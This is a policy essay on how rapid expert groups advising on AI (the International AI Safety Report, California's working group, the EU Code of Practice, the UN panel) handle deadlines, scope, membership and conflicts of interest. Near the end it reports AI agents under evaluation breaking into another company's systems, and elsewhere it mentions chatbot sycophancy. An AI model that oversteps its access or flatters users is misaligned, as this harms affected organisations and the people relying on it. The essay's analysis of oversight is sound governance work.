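Publishing advice in stages provides a first answer sooner and leaves it open to revision. The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest example in AI. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its writers published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. Between the full reports, they published two short updates, one on AI's capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards that November. In the October update, Bengio and colleagues explained that a yearly report was too infrequent because AI sometimes changed significantly within weeks.

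The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. He leads a writing team of more than 30 members, which has full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to a panel, which comments on a draft, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The writers use these comments "where appropriate", so a country's nominee cannot veto a sentence, unlike a member of a committee that works by consensus.

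The weakness of this arrangement is that it hides disagreement among the advisers. The published account of the process mentions no vote or minority report. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government. The writers do describe disputes among researchers. The first update, for instance, gave evidence for and against the view that newer models genuinely reason. But readers cannot tell whether the advisers themselves disagreed.

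The short updates also seem to have had much less outside review. In the second full report, Bengio and colleagues thank 48 companies and civil society organisations and about 70 informal reviewers. The first update lists five people who commented and the second lists three, although the country panel also gave feedback on both. Shorter texts on fewer subjects need fewer reviewers, so haste may explain only part of the difference. Still, a convener who orders quick updates should expect fewer outsiders to check them.

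More time did not bring wider coverage. The 2025 report dealt with bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 report states that it left these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. The aim was to complement the work of other bodies, including the UN panel. The gap came from this narrower mandate, so a later deadline would not have filled it.

California's working group on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, went through one cycle of draft, comment and revision. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on 29 September 2024, just after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the same subject. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by the summer, and they met both deadlines. The draft came out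 on 18 March 2025, 170 days after the request, and the comment period closed 21 days later. The final report followed on 17 June, 261 days after the request, so a group with a six-month limit would have had to stop at the draft.

The Governor of California (2025) described the public participation as "robust". The group received just over 60 submissions, with universities, businesses and civil society organisations each supplying at least a quarter. Bommasani and colleagues report that they then added new evidence of risks, acknowledged that mandatory disclosure might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech, and strengthened their case against defining risky models only by the computing power used to train them. They credit these changes jointly to further review, the comments and the pace of AI, so it is unclear how many the comments caused.

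The group also summarised criticisms that it did not accept, without naming the critics. For example, commenters disagreed about computing-power thresholds, and the report gives both positions. This is more than the *International AI Safety Report* offers, but it covers only outsiders' objections, and any disagreement among the group's own members stayed private.

The extra three months added little on subjects outside the group's mandate. Many commenters wanted more on particular uses of AI, and some raised its effects on work. The final report lists these as matters for further inquiry but still doesn't cover jobs or the environmental effects of data centres. The group said its scope reflected how it had understood the governor's request. A convener who wants those subjects covered has to ask for them at the start, because a comment period comes too late to add them.

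The timing did suit the legislature. By September 2025, less than three months after the final report, a new bill, SB 53, was before an Assembly committee. It sought to implement the group's recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and was much narrower than the vetoed bill. It became law and took effect in January 2026. This is good evidence that the advice was useful by the date of the decision, but weaker evidence that it was sound, because the governor, having rejected a broader bill, had his own reasons to welcome a narrower one.

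### A day-by-day budget for 120 days

The schedule below is one workable way to divide 120 calendar days. It assumes that the convener has already appointed the members, checked their interests, hired staff and settled the terms of reference. If the 120 days start with a minister's announcement, all of that preparation has to fit within them.

| Days | Work | Can more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
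| 1–5 | Hold the first meeting, agree the work plan and publish questions for outsiders | Slightly |
| 6–35 | Keep the consultation open while staff review the research | No |
| 36–50 | Read the replies, check the evidence and question selected contributors | Yes |
| 51–65 | Debate the findings and options | Slightly |
| 66–70 | Complete a full draft | Yes |
| 71–84 | Send the draft to outside reviewers | No |
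| 85–98 | Revise the draft and search again for new evidence | Yes |
| 99–108 | Let members read the final text and write any dissent | No |
| 109–115 | Edit, check references and prepare for publication | Yes |
| 116–120 | Keep in reserve for delays, then deliver | No |

The consultation, the outside review and the members' last reading all depend on how fast people outside the staff can work, and together they take 54 days. They have to happen in sequence, because reviewers need a draft and members cannot decide whether to dissent from a text that is still changing. With five more days to get started, even a group with unlimited staff would need about two months. A convener who has less time than that should ask for a short memo on one question and say openly that nobody outside the group has checked it.

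The 30-day consultation window is a matter of judgment. California's group received about 60 submissions in 21 days, but respondents were commenting on a finished draft, which is easier than answering open questions. The group then took 70 days to consider the comments and revise its text. The schedule here allows 29 days for both tasks, and a group that relies on busy academics working in their spare time will probably run late.

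Weekends and holidays make the schedule tighter than it looks. The American task force's 120 days run from 15 October 2026 to 12 February 2027, but only about 80 are working days, since the period includes Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year as well as weekends. Under this schedule, the outside review would run from 24 December to 6 January, when few reviewers are working.

When a group falls behind, the members' final reading is the easiest step to cut, because by then the text looks finished and the deadline is close. A group that loses two weeks early on should keep that reading and ask the convener either to drop a question or to accept part of the answer after the deadline.

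## Writing the mandate so that important risks are not dropped

By the time the 120-day schedule starts, the mandate may already have determined which risks the group will study.

### How a mandate selects risks

The wording of the question has the most obvious effect on which risks the experts cover. Experts who must explain how a country can gain from AI will read different research from those who must explain what could go wrong with it. California's working group, for example, left out jobs because of how it interpreted its request. A convener can also explicitly exclude subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage when Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope, after what they describe as extensive consultation.

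The department that commissions the advice tends to ask about things it has the power to change. NERVTAG's focus on influenza is direct evidence that a client department influenced one standing committee, and temporary groups probably face the same influence.

Dividing the work into themes, such as the eight that Canada's task force used or the three areas of the American risk report, makes someone responsible for each listed subject. But a risk that falls between two themes is assigned to no one, and each member may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. This is plausible, though none of the cases here demonstrates it.

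A short deadline could narrow the group's attention further, whatever the mandate. Staff who have a month to review research will find figures on cyberattacks sooner than figures on the slow loss of human skills. Members will start from the risks they already know. A group that must give the minister recommendations by a fixed date also has a reason to prefer risks for which someone has already designed a policy.

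All three effects are plausible, but there is little evidence that deadlines cause them in AI advice. The closest evidence comes from the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that staff at the European AI Office constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, leaving nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. But they were describing an understaffed permanent office, and their complaint resembles Wendy Barclay's about NERVTAG's crowded agendas.

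### The EU's Code of Practice, draft by draft

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to doing so. The European Commission's AI Office selected independent experts to write the Code. They had from October 2024 until 2 May 2025, slightly longer than a rapid task force gets, but they wrote each draft in much less time.

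Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Drafters who stress the first condition will list fewer risks than those who stress the second.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six systemic risks and invites readers to suggest others. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains the selection. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, the drafters considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether existing work had shown that aspects of it were assessable. These criteria openly favour familiar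 and measurable risks.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had simplification as one of its main aims. It also moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, a change that *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reported with alarm. The table shows the list in all four versions. "Compulsory" means compulsory for companies that sign the Code.

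| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies may identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five, with automated AI research now part of "loss of human oversight" | Companies must consider a further list, including privacy and the environment |
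| Third draft, March 2025 | Four, without discrimination | The further list, now including discrimination, becomes optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must draw on a list of examples, then decide which are systemic |

The drafters said they made the March change because other laws dealt better with the optional risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, examined each of those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so its requirements do not cover a company that only develops a model. The AI Act's own protections for rights mostly apply to finished systems, and may not cover a system built on a risky model. How data protection law applies to models was still under discussion.

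The drafters had other arguments, which their critics restated in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter whose signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights. One was that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks that many companies already used, but the signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Another was that such risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models, but the signatories replied that the Act makes model providers responsible whatever duties others have.

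The drafters also relied on a narrow reading of the first part of the legal definition. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that the Act's lead negotiators rejected this reading in a public letter, because a risk can also result from large numbers of people using a model. CDT added that discrimination might qualify even on the narrow reading, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against it.

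The words "specific to" support the drafters, but the definition alone cannot explain why they changed their minds. It was the same in December, when they treated discrimination as compulsory.

Some critics thought even the short list went too far. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, objected that companies could not reasonably assess "harmful manipulation" by looking at a model alone. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, argued in *EU AI Act* that the compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers.

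The final version moved partway towards the rights groups' position. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to start from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Its examples include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and, for the first time, concentration of power. A company must consider these but can conclude that none is systemic for its model, whereas it must always assess the four compulsory risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a compromise and finds almost nothing about fundamental rights in the four compulsory risks, apart from a limited reference under manipulation. The drafters spoke of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

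Harm to "human agency" disappeared with much less notice. The first two drafts mentioned it among the further risks, but it is missing from the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quoted in March and from the final examples. Their article, CDT's paper and the joint letter contain no objection to its removal. Organisations working on discrimination and child protection read every draft, but apparently no organisation did the same for human agency.

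### Did the deadline shorten the EU list?

The drafters had little time. They published the second draft 21 days after comments on the first closed on 28 November 2024, having received 354 survey responses. They said lack of time was the reason both drafts were missing detail, especially on the indicators for measuring compliance.

The risk list does not fit this explanation well. It got shorter over the months, and the final Code did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, even though it came out more than two months late. Biased outputs, privacy violations and non-consensual intimate images all ended up off that list, although the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in the joint letter, counted them among harms that were "already well established". Loss of control, which is much harder to measure, stayed on the list throughout.

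The legal definition and the wish to make compliance easy explain the outcome better than speed does. The signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign it. They offered no direct evidence, but drafters of a voluntary code do have a reason to avoid demands that companies might refuse, and they would have had the same reason in a slower process.

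### A British mandate centred on growth

Peter Kyle, Britain's science secretary, commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency. Although one person led the work, it had the timetable of a rapid task force. Clifford was due to deliver his recommendations that September, according to Innovation News Network's *New Action Plan will ensure UK reaps the benefits of AI*. The government published the plan and its response together on 13 January 2025 (UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, 2025), 171 days after it had published the mandate.

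The terms of reference for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) set its purpose as using AI to raise growth and productivity and bring tangible benefits to citizens. Wiggin, a law firm, listed computing infrastructure, skilled workers, access to data and wider adoption among the plan's subjects. According to the UK government, the 50 recommendations aim to grow the AI sector, increase adoption across the economy, and improve products and services.

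Neither the purpose nor the three aims name a risk, though Kyle promised "safe adoption" in the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the statement that launched the work. A mandate like this lets an adviser discuss safety, but mainly as a condition for adoption. Unreliable software that puts hospitals off AI clearly belongs in such a plan, but it is less clear where an adviser would address the loss of a clerk's job to software that works well.

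The government said Clifford would interview people from civil society and regulators as well as industry. That broadens the range of sources, but someone invited to discuss growth may never get to explain a risk that has little to do with growth.

There is a good case for the narrow focus. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year, and a government that fails to use the technology also harms people, for example through worse public services. Other British bodies already worked on AI safety, and Kyle pointed to Britain's leadership in that field in his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The focus also helped keep the plan to 25 pages, which Osborne Clarke, another law firm, considered succinct by government standards.

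Clifford called backing AI "a crucial asymmetric bet", meaning that the country stood to gain much more than it could lose. Someone has to estimate both the possible gains and the possible losses to know whether that is true, and the stated purpose covers only the gains. A minister who wants a growth plan can reasonably leave estimating the losses to another body, provided that somebody compares the two estimates before the government commits money.

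The government published this mandate at the outset, so time pressure during the work cannot explain it. Kyle may have kept it narrow so that Clifford could finish quickly, in which case the deadline shaped it indirectly. But Kyle wanted growth anyway, and would probably have asked much the same question if Clifford had had an extra year.

### Comparing both with one list of risks

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into eight categories, which can be used to check which risks are covered. The table shows the final Code for the EU and the stated purpose and aims for Britain. For Britain, "not named" therefore means that the government's request did not name the risk, though individual recommendations may mention it.

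| Category in the 2026 report | Final EU Code | Purpose and aims of the British plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | On the wider list, as illegal content and intimate images | Not named |
| Influence and manipulation | Compulsory | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Not named |
| Biological and chemical risks | Compulsory | Not named |
| Reliability challenges | Partly on the wider list, as major accidents | Not named |
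| Loss of control | Compulsory | Not named |
| Labour market impacts | Not named; "economic security" comes closest | Not named, although productivity is |
| Risks to human autonomy | Not named; manipulation overlaps with it | Not named |

The Code makes four of the eight risks compulsory, but the list of eight is a lenient test because Bengio and colleagues also selected risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities. If an assessor adds the four subjects they dropped after 2025, the Code's score falls to four out of twelve. Concentration of power, which is on the Code's wider list, has no category of its own in the 2026 report.

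The two documents also share authors. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and chaired one of the Code's working groups, and at least three others who helped lead the Code's drafting contributed to the report. The documents' agreement about which risks matter is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if entirely different people had written them.

The 2026 report also came out after both documents, so it can't fairly show what their writers should have known. An auditor would do better to combine several lists from organisations with different purposes, using lists that existed when each group started, such as the interim version of May 2024. Employment is one omission that such a comparison can find. The EU drafters, the British government and California's working group had different deadlines and different reasons for their scope, but none of them treated AI's effect on jobs as a separate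 subject.

### Keeping omissions visible

Any group has to leave some risks out, but a convener can at least make sure that the omissions are deliberate and visible to outsiders. The following procedure adds little time to the 120-day schedule, although nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Make a long list before scoping.** Before the first meeting, staff combine at least two published lists of AI risks that organisations compiled for different purposes. The eight categories above, the four subjects dropped after 2025 and the Code's wider list together give about twenty entries. Staff then ask departments other than the client what is missing. The convener writes the terms of reference only after reading the result.
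2. **Publish an omitted-risk log.** This is a list of the risks that the group considered and left out, with reasons. It should appear with the consultation questions by day 5, and again in the final report. Four reasons cover most cases: the convener has no power over the risk, another body covers it, there is too little evidence, or there is too little time. Where the reason is another body, staff should ask that body whether it agrees.
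3. **Give one member the excluded risks.** This member looks for them in the consultation replies and in the news, and needs some staff time to do it properly. Without an owner, the log is likely to remain unread until publication.
4. **Review the scope near the midpoint.** Day 50 is the best moment in the schedule, because staff have read the replies and members have not yet started to debate their findings. The member with the excluded risks speaks first. If the group wants to add a risk, it must drop or shorten something else, or ask the convener for more time. The terms of reference should therefore promise an answer within two days.

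The EU process gives some support for publishing the log. The drafters had listed the risks they made optional and explained why, so CDT could test their reason against each law during the comment period, and the final Code partly reversed the change. Nobody published a reason for dropping human agency, and the final Code did not restore it.

The log below is for an imaginary 120-day group that has to advise on using AI in public services.

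| Risk left out | Reason on day 5 | Who covers it | Decision on day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making biological weapons | Another body covers it | The national AI safety institute, which confirmed this on day 3 | Still out |
| Energy use of data centres | No power over it | The energy ministry, which confirmed this on day 4 | Still out |
| Job losses among clerical staff | Too little time for a survey | Nobody | Brought in, because two unions sent usable figures; the group shortens its chapter on procurement |
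| Staff losing skills as they rely on AI | Too little evidence | Nobody | Still out; the group recommends a study |

The entries marked "nobody" deserve the most attention from the convener, who may be the only person able to assign them. "Too little time" is also worth allowing as a reason for an omission, even though it is embarrassing to publish. If many rapid groups kept such logs, researchers could compare how often members blamed omissions on the deadline with how often they blamed the mandate.

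## Choosing members and handling conflicts of interest

The members of a group decide which risks to put in the omitted-risk log and which to bring back at the midpoint. A convener who appoints a narrow group can therefore undo a well-written mandate.

### Why haste favours familiar people

Suppose a minister wants ten experts to meet in two weeks. Officials have to find candidates, judge their expertise, check their financial interests and agree terms with their employers. They have already done most of this for anyone who sat on last year's committee. A stranger may be better qualified, but officials would need days to establish that, and a bad choice would embarrass them. Calling people they know is a sensible way to meet the deadline, so officials do it even when nobody wants to exclude anyone, as happened in the first weeks of SAGE.

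The time required narrows the field further. The American task force has about 80 working days, so a member who gives it half their time needs 40 free days, starting almost at once. A company's policy staff can treat that as part of their job, but this usually isn't possible for a lecturer in the middle of term, the only lawyer at a small charity, or a self-employed translator whose trade AI is changing. A translator who earns $500 a day would lose $20,000 in income by giving 40 days of unpaid advice. Even if the invitations were fair, the group would therefore lean towards large organisations, many of which have money at stake in AI.

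A convener can appoint friends even with a whole year to choose members, so a short deadline is to blame for a poor choice only if the same convener would have chosen differently with more time.

### Five remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves | Time it takes once the deadline is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing register of vetted experts | Officials' small circle of contacts | Experts who never joined, or whose field is new | A few days |
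| Open call | The same, and it reaches strangers | People who cannot free the time | Weeks or months |
| Quotas by discipline or interest | A lopsided group | Any interest that nobody thought to count | Little, if there is a register |
| Paid time | The advantage of people with an employer's backing | Employers who refuse to release staff | Little, if officials set the rate in advance |
| Separate roles for advisers and witnesses | Interested parties writing the conclusions | Advisers who do not know what to ask | Little |

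The UN's AI panel shows how long an open call can take. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* records that the Secretary-General proposed 40 names on 4 February 2026 and that their terms began on 12 February. The list of names came 96 days after the call closed, which is not much less than the 120 days the members then took to produce a report. Diplomacy probably took up some of the 96 days, but the reading alone was a large job. At ten minutes an application, one person working full time would need about eleven weeks to read them all once.

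A national call would attract fewer people, but a 120-day group still doesn't have time for one. It needs a register like the one Hallett proposed, which officials fill through open calls in quiet years.

Quotas balance membership only on the characteristics they cover. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allowed the panel no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, who come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Three of these companies are American and the fourth has an American parent, but none of the four people counted toward the limit of two Americans. Those two places went to professors in Minnesota and Colorado. Because the affiliation limit applies to each company separately, twenty companies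 could have filled all forty seats. A convener worried about commercial influence has to limit commercial interests as a whole.

Pay is the simplest of the five to arrange. The UN resolution encourages donors to cover travel for participants from developing countries, but it does not provide for a fee. The members' workload was heavy. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online between March and July, or about one every two days.

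### What American law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that US federal agencies set up or use for advice. Each group's membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view. The agency files a charter stating the group's purpose, and a federal official attends the meetings. The public normally gets at least 15 days' notice of a meeting and may attend unless the agency has a legal reason to close it. Minutes, drafts and working papers are open to inspection, with exceptions for matters like trade secrets. A short inquiry can follow all of these rules, since even a group with 120 days can easily give 15 days' notice.

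The government's conflict-of-interest rules depend on a member's role. Someone appointed for their own judgment usually becomes a "special government employee", who must disclose financial interests and stay out of matters that affect those interests, unless the agency grants a waiver. A "representative" speaks openly for a group, such as an industry or a trade union, and is exempt from those rules because everyone is assumed to know whose interests they represent. The weakness of this system is that an agency can avoid the disclosure by classifying an expert as a representative.

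The Act does not apply if all the members are permanent federal employees, or if officials collect individual opinions without asking for joint advice. Committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve are exempt, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, follow separate, lighter rules. Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee can often meet in private.

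The exemption for federal employees still applies when outsiders take part in an official group, as long as the outsiders have no vote or veto. A federal appeals court held this in 2005, in a case about the energy task force that Vice President Dick Cheney had led. An AI task force made up of officials could therefore hear from the same few companies every week in private, with no duty under the Act to balance the viewpoints represented.

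### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers to review climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were known for disputing parts of the mainstream assessment. They began in early April and had until 28 May to give the Energy Department a draft. The department published their report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, on 29 July. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to revoke the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles.

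The group had held no public meetings. Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August, arguing that the department had ignored the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The government replied that the Act did not apply because the five had only exchanged facts and information. Judge William Young, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, rejected that argument in September and ruled in January 2026 that the department had violated the Act.

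The department had dissolved the group soon after the suit began, and the ruling came six months after the report. In February 2026 the EPA revoked the 2009 finding anyway. It based the revocation on legal arguments about its own powers and said it had not relied on the report. More than 85 scientists outside the government had responded much faster than the court, sending the department a joint critique of over 400 pages within five weeks of the report's publication.

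Two months is very little time for such a review. The five members wrote in their preface that the short timeline had kept them from covering every topic, and that they had concentrated on subjects which earlier assessments had played down or left out. The deadline therefore explains why the report had gaps, but the members decided which topics to omit, and Wright had selected them. With a year, the same five people could have covered more topics, but they would have been no more likely to defend the mainstream view. The secrecy also did harm, because critics could not point out errors until the EPA was already citing the text.

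### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel had a similarly short time to write, but its selection process was far more open. A draft resolution of May 2025 would have had a committee of 20 choose the members, with half the committee elected by member states and half appointed by the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. The final resolution dropped the committee and left the Secretary-General to draw up the list of names.

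Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the General Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the Americans called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions.

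On paper, the rules on conflicts grew stricter during the negotiations. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A United Nations draft of 24 June required disclosure, as did the final text, from candidates and from members throughout their terms. But the final text omits the words "potential and perceived". It also contains no rule on who examines the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must step aside. Donations to the panel, however, must be public.

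According to the Council on Foreign Relations, such gaps arose because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel then had to write its own procedures while writing its report. Almost every government wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but the council's analyst, who had negotiated for a bloc of developing countries, doubted that this was possible when four of the forty members had their main jobs at such companies.

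### Doubts about the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests. It had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much they gave or any conditions. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

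Tucker and colleagues compared three existing systems. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database. WHO discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to publish individual declarations and set up a standing committee with recusal rules, under which a member with a conflict withdraws from the discussion. This seems right for a rapid group too, since members can fill in a form before the first meeting and publishing it takes a day.

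The same critics asked why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. The emphasis may equally reflect the members' honest view of what matters most. Without a published account of how the panel ranked its topics, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

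Another dispute concerned the panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traced the gradual removal of people from official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined", and the EU's AI Act did not restore it, though the Act does describe AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio argued that policymakers who start from such a definition will overlook the companies responsible. For example, the panel wrote that chatbots had "developed sycophancy", although developers had trained them in ways that encouraged flattery and executives had then released them.

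Salvaggio linked the wording partly to co-chair Yoshua Bengio's concern about AI escaping human control. This link is hard to establish, because the OECD had removed "human-defined" before the panel existed. The panel's report also named design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, in a passage Salvaggio praised. He has a good point about the wording, but it is weak evidence that the choice of members biased the report. It is also unclear whether haste was to blame, since copying the OECD's existing definition would have been quicker.

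Questions about money arose again in September. On the 21st, the panel released its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

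In its FAQ, the UN responds to doubts about independence by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. This does not adequately address the September reports, because a disclosure that stays inside the UN does nothing to reassure outsiders. An acknowledged conflict does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was harsh on OpenAI. But that harshness does not rule out donor influence, because donors can have views about which risks deserve attention as well as which firms deserve blame. If the panel had published its members' declarations in March, readers could have weighed such ties before reading the brief.

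### A task force with a corporate sponsor

A company can also help run a task force. Nvidia, which makes the chips that much of AI runs on, convened one on AI and work with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation. The task force's final report made 19 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, published on 2 December 2026. The balance and openness rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act would not normally apply to the group, because no federal agency set it up.

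Sponsored advice can still be sound. The task force found that current data do not show mass unemployment caused by AI and that the evidence on hiring is mixed. The UN panel, which Nvidia does not fund, likewise concluded that research does not yet clearly show AI's effects on jobs. SCSP was also careful to note that a rise in new business applications had begun before generative AI was widely available. For adoption, it cited a May paper in which about 45% of workers used generative AI, but an August update put the share at 40.5%.

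The recommendations deserve closer scrutiny than the facts. Several would use public money to increase the use of AI, which would raise demand for chips. These include subsidised accounts and usage credits for students and small businesses, and more government-backed AI infrastructure hubs. The task force also proposed an AI Prosperity Fund to help workers and communities, and listed revenue from the AI sector as a possible source of money. That could cost the sponsor something, but the task force gave no amount or mechanism.

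A reader can apply the same test to any sponsored group by comparing how specific its recommendations are when they would earn the sponsor money and when they would cost it money. If those that would earn it money are much more specific, that is a reason to look for a second opinion but not proof of bias, because training workers to use AI may be good policy whoever profits from it.

### Whether company staff should be members

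Excluding companies altogether has a serious drawback, because they know things about frontier AI that nobody else does. The UN panel noted that computing power, data and expertise in evaluating models are concentrated where companies build AI. In the OpenAI incident, for example, the company's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests, which outsiders did not have, and found three similar incidents and later a fourth.

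The case for making company staff full members is that they can correct the group's mistakes as they happen. A witness answers the questions advisers ask, and advisers who have never trained a frontier model may not think of the right ones. This matters more under a deadline, when there may be no time for a second hearing.

However, making company employees members gives the group less inside knowledge than it seems to. Employees usually have to keep their employer's secrets whether or not they are members, and one company's engineer knows little about a rival's unpublished work. An OpenAI employee on the UN panel could not have warned it about the incident in June, because the company had not yet understood what was happening. Members also help decide which risks to leave out and how strongly to word a recommendation, and an employee's conflict of interest does the most harm in those decisions.

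Companies heard only as witnesses take no part in those decisions. The UN Security Council used this model in September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed it (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). By contrast, the new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, Common Dreams reports. Companies tend to send executives as witnesses, however, and an executive may know less about a failed test than the engineer who ran it. A convener should therefore ask for the engineer by job description and also request written answers.

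Disclosure with recusal is a compromise in which company staff join the group, declare their interests and withdraw when a conflict arises. It works well when the group is assessing one firm's conduct, but it is impractical when the question affects the whole industry, such as whether to license frontier models, because all company staff would have to withdraw from most of the debate. A small group might also lose the members who understood the subject best just as it was drafting the key chapter.

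The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, suggested a more workable mixture of members while governments were negotiating the UN resolution. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) reserved the main committee for experts with no direct ties to industry or government and placed working groups of 15 to 20 specialists beneath it. Its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would allow each working group up to three people with ties to industry and give companies their own advisory council. Company experts could then contribute to the technical work without deciding the conclusions.

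A 120-day group is too small for four working groups, but it can copy the principle:

| Question before the group | Role for company staff |
|---|---|
| How a model works or what a test found | Witnesses, who also check the technical passages of the draft for errors |
| Whether one company behaved properly | Witnesses only, with the same right to reply as any other party |
| What the law should require of all companies | Witnesses, heard alongside the people who would bear the harm |
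| Which risks to leave out, and the final wording | None |

The group should publish any correction it accepts from a company, so readers can see whether the company was correcting errors or negotiating the findings. The conflict-of-interest rule should also cover people who recently left a company or still own its shares. If the convener can't find an independent expert on an essential subject, appointing one company employee with a published declaration of interests is better than guessing, provided the employee has no vote on the recommendations.

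## Consulting people outside the group within weeks
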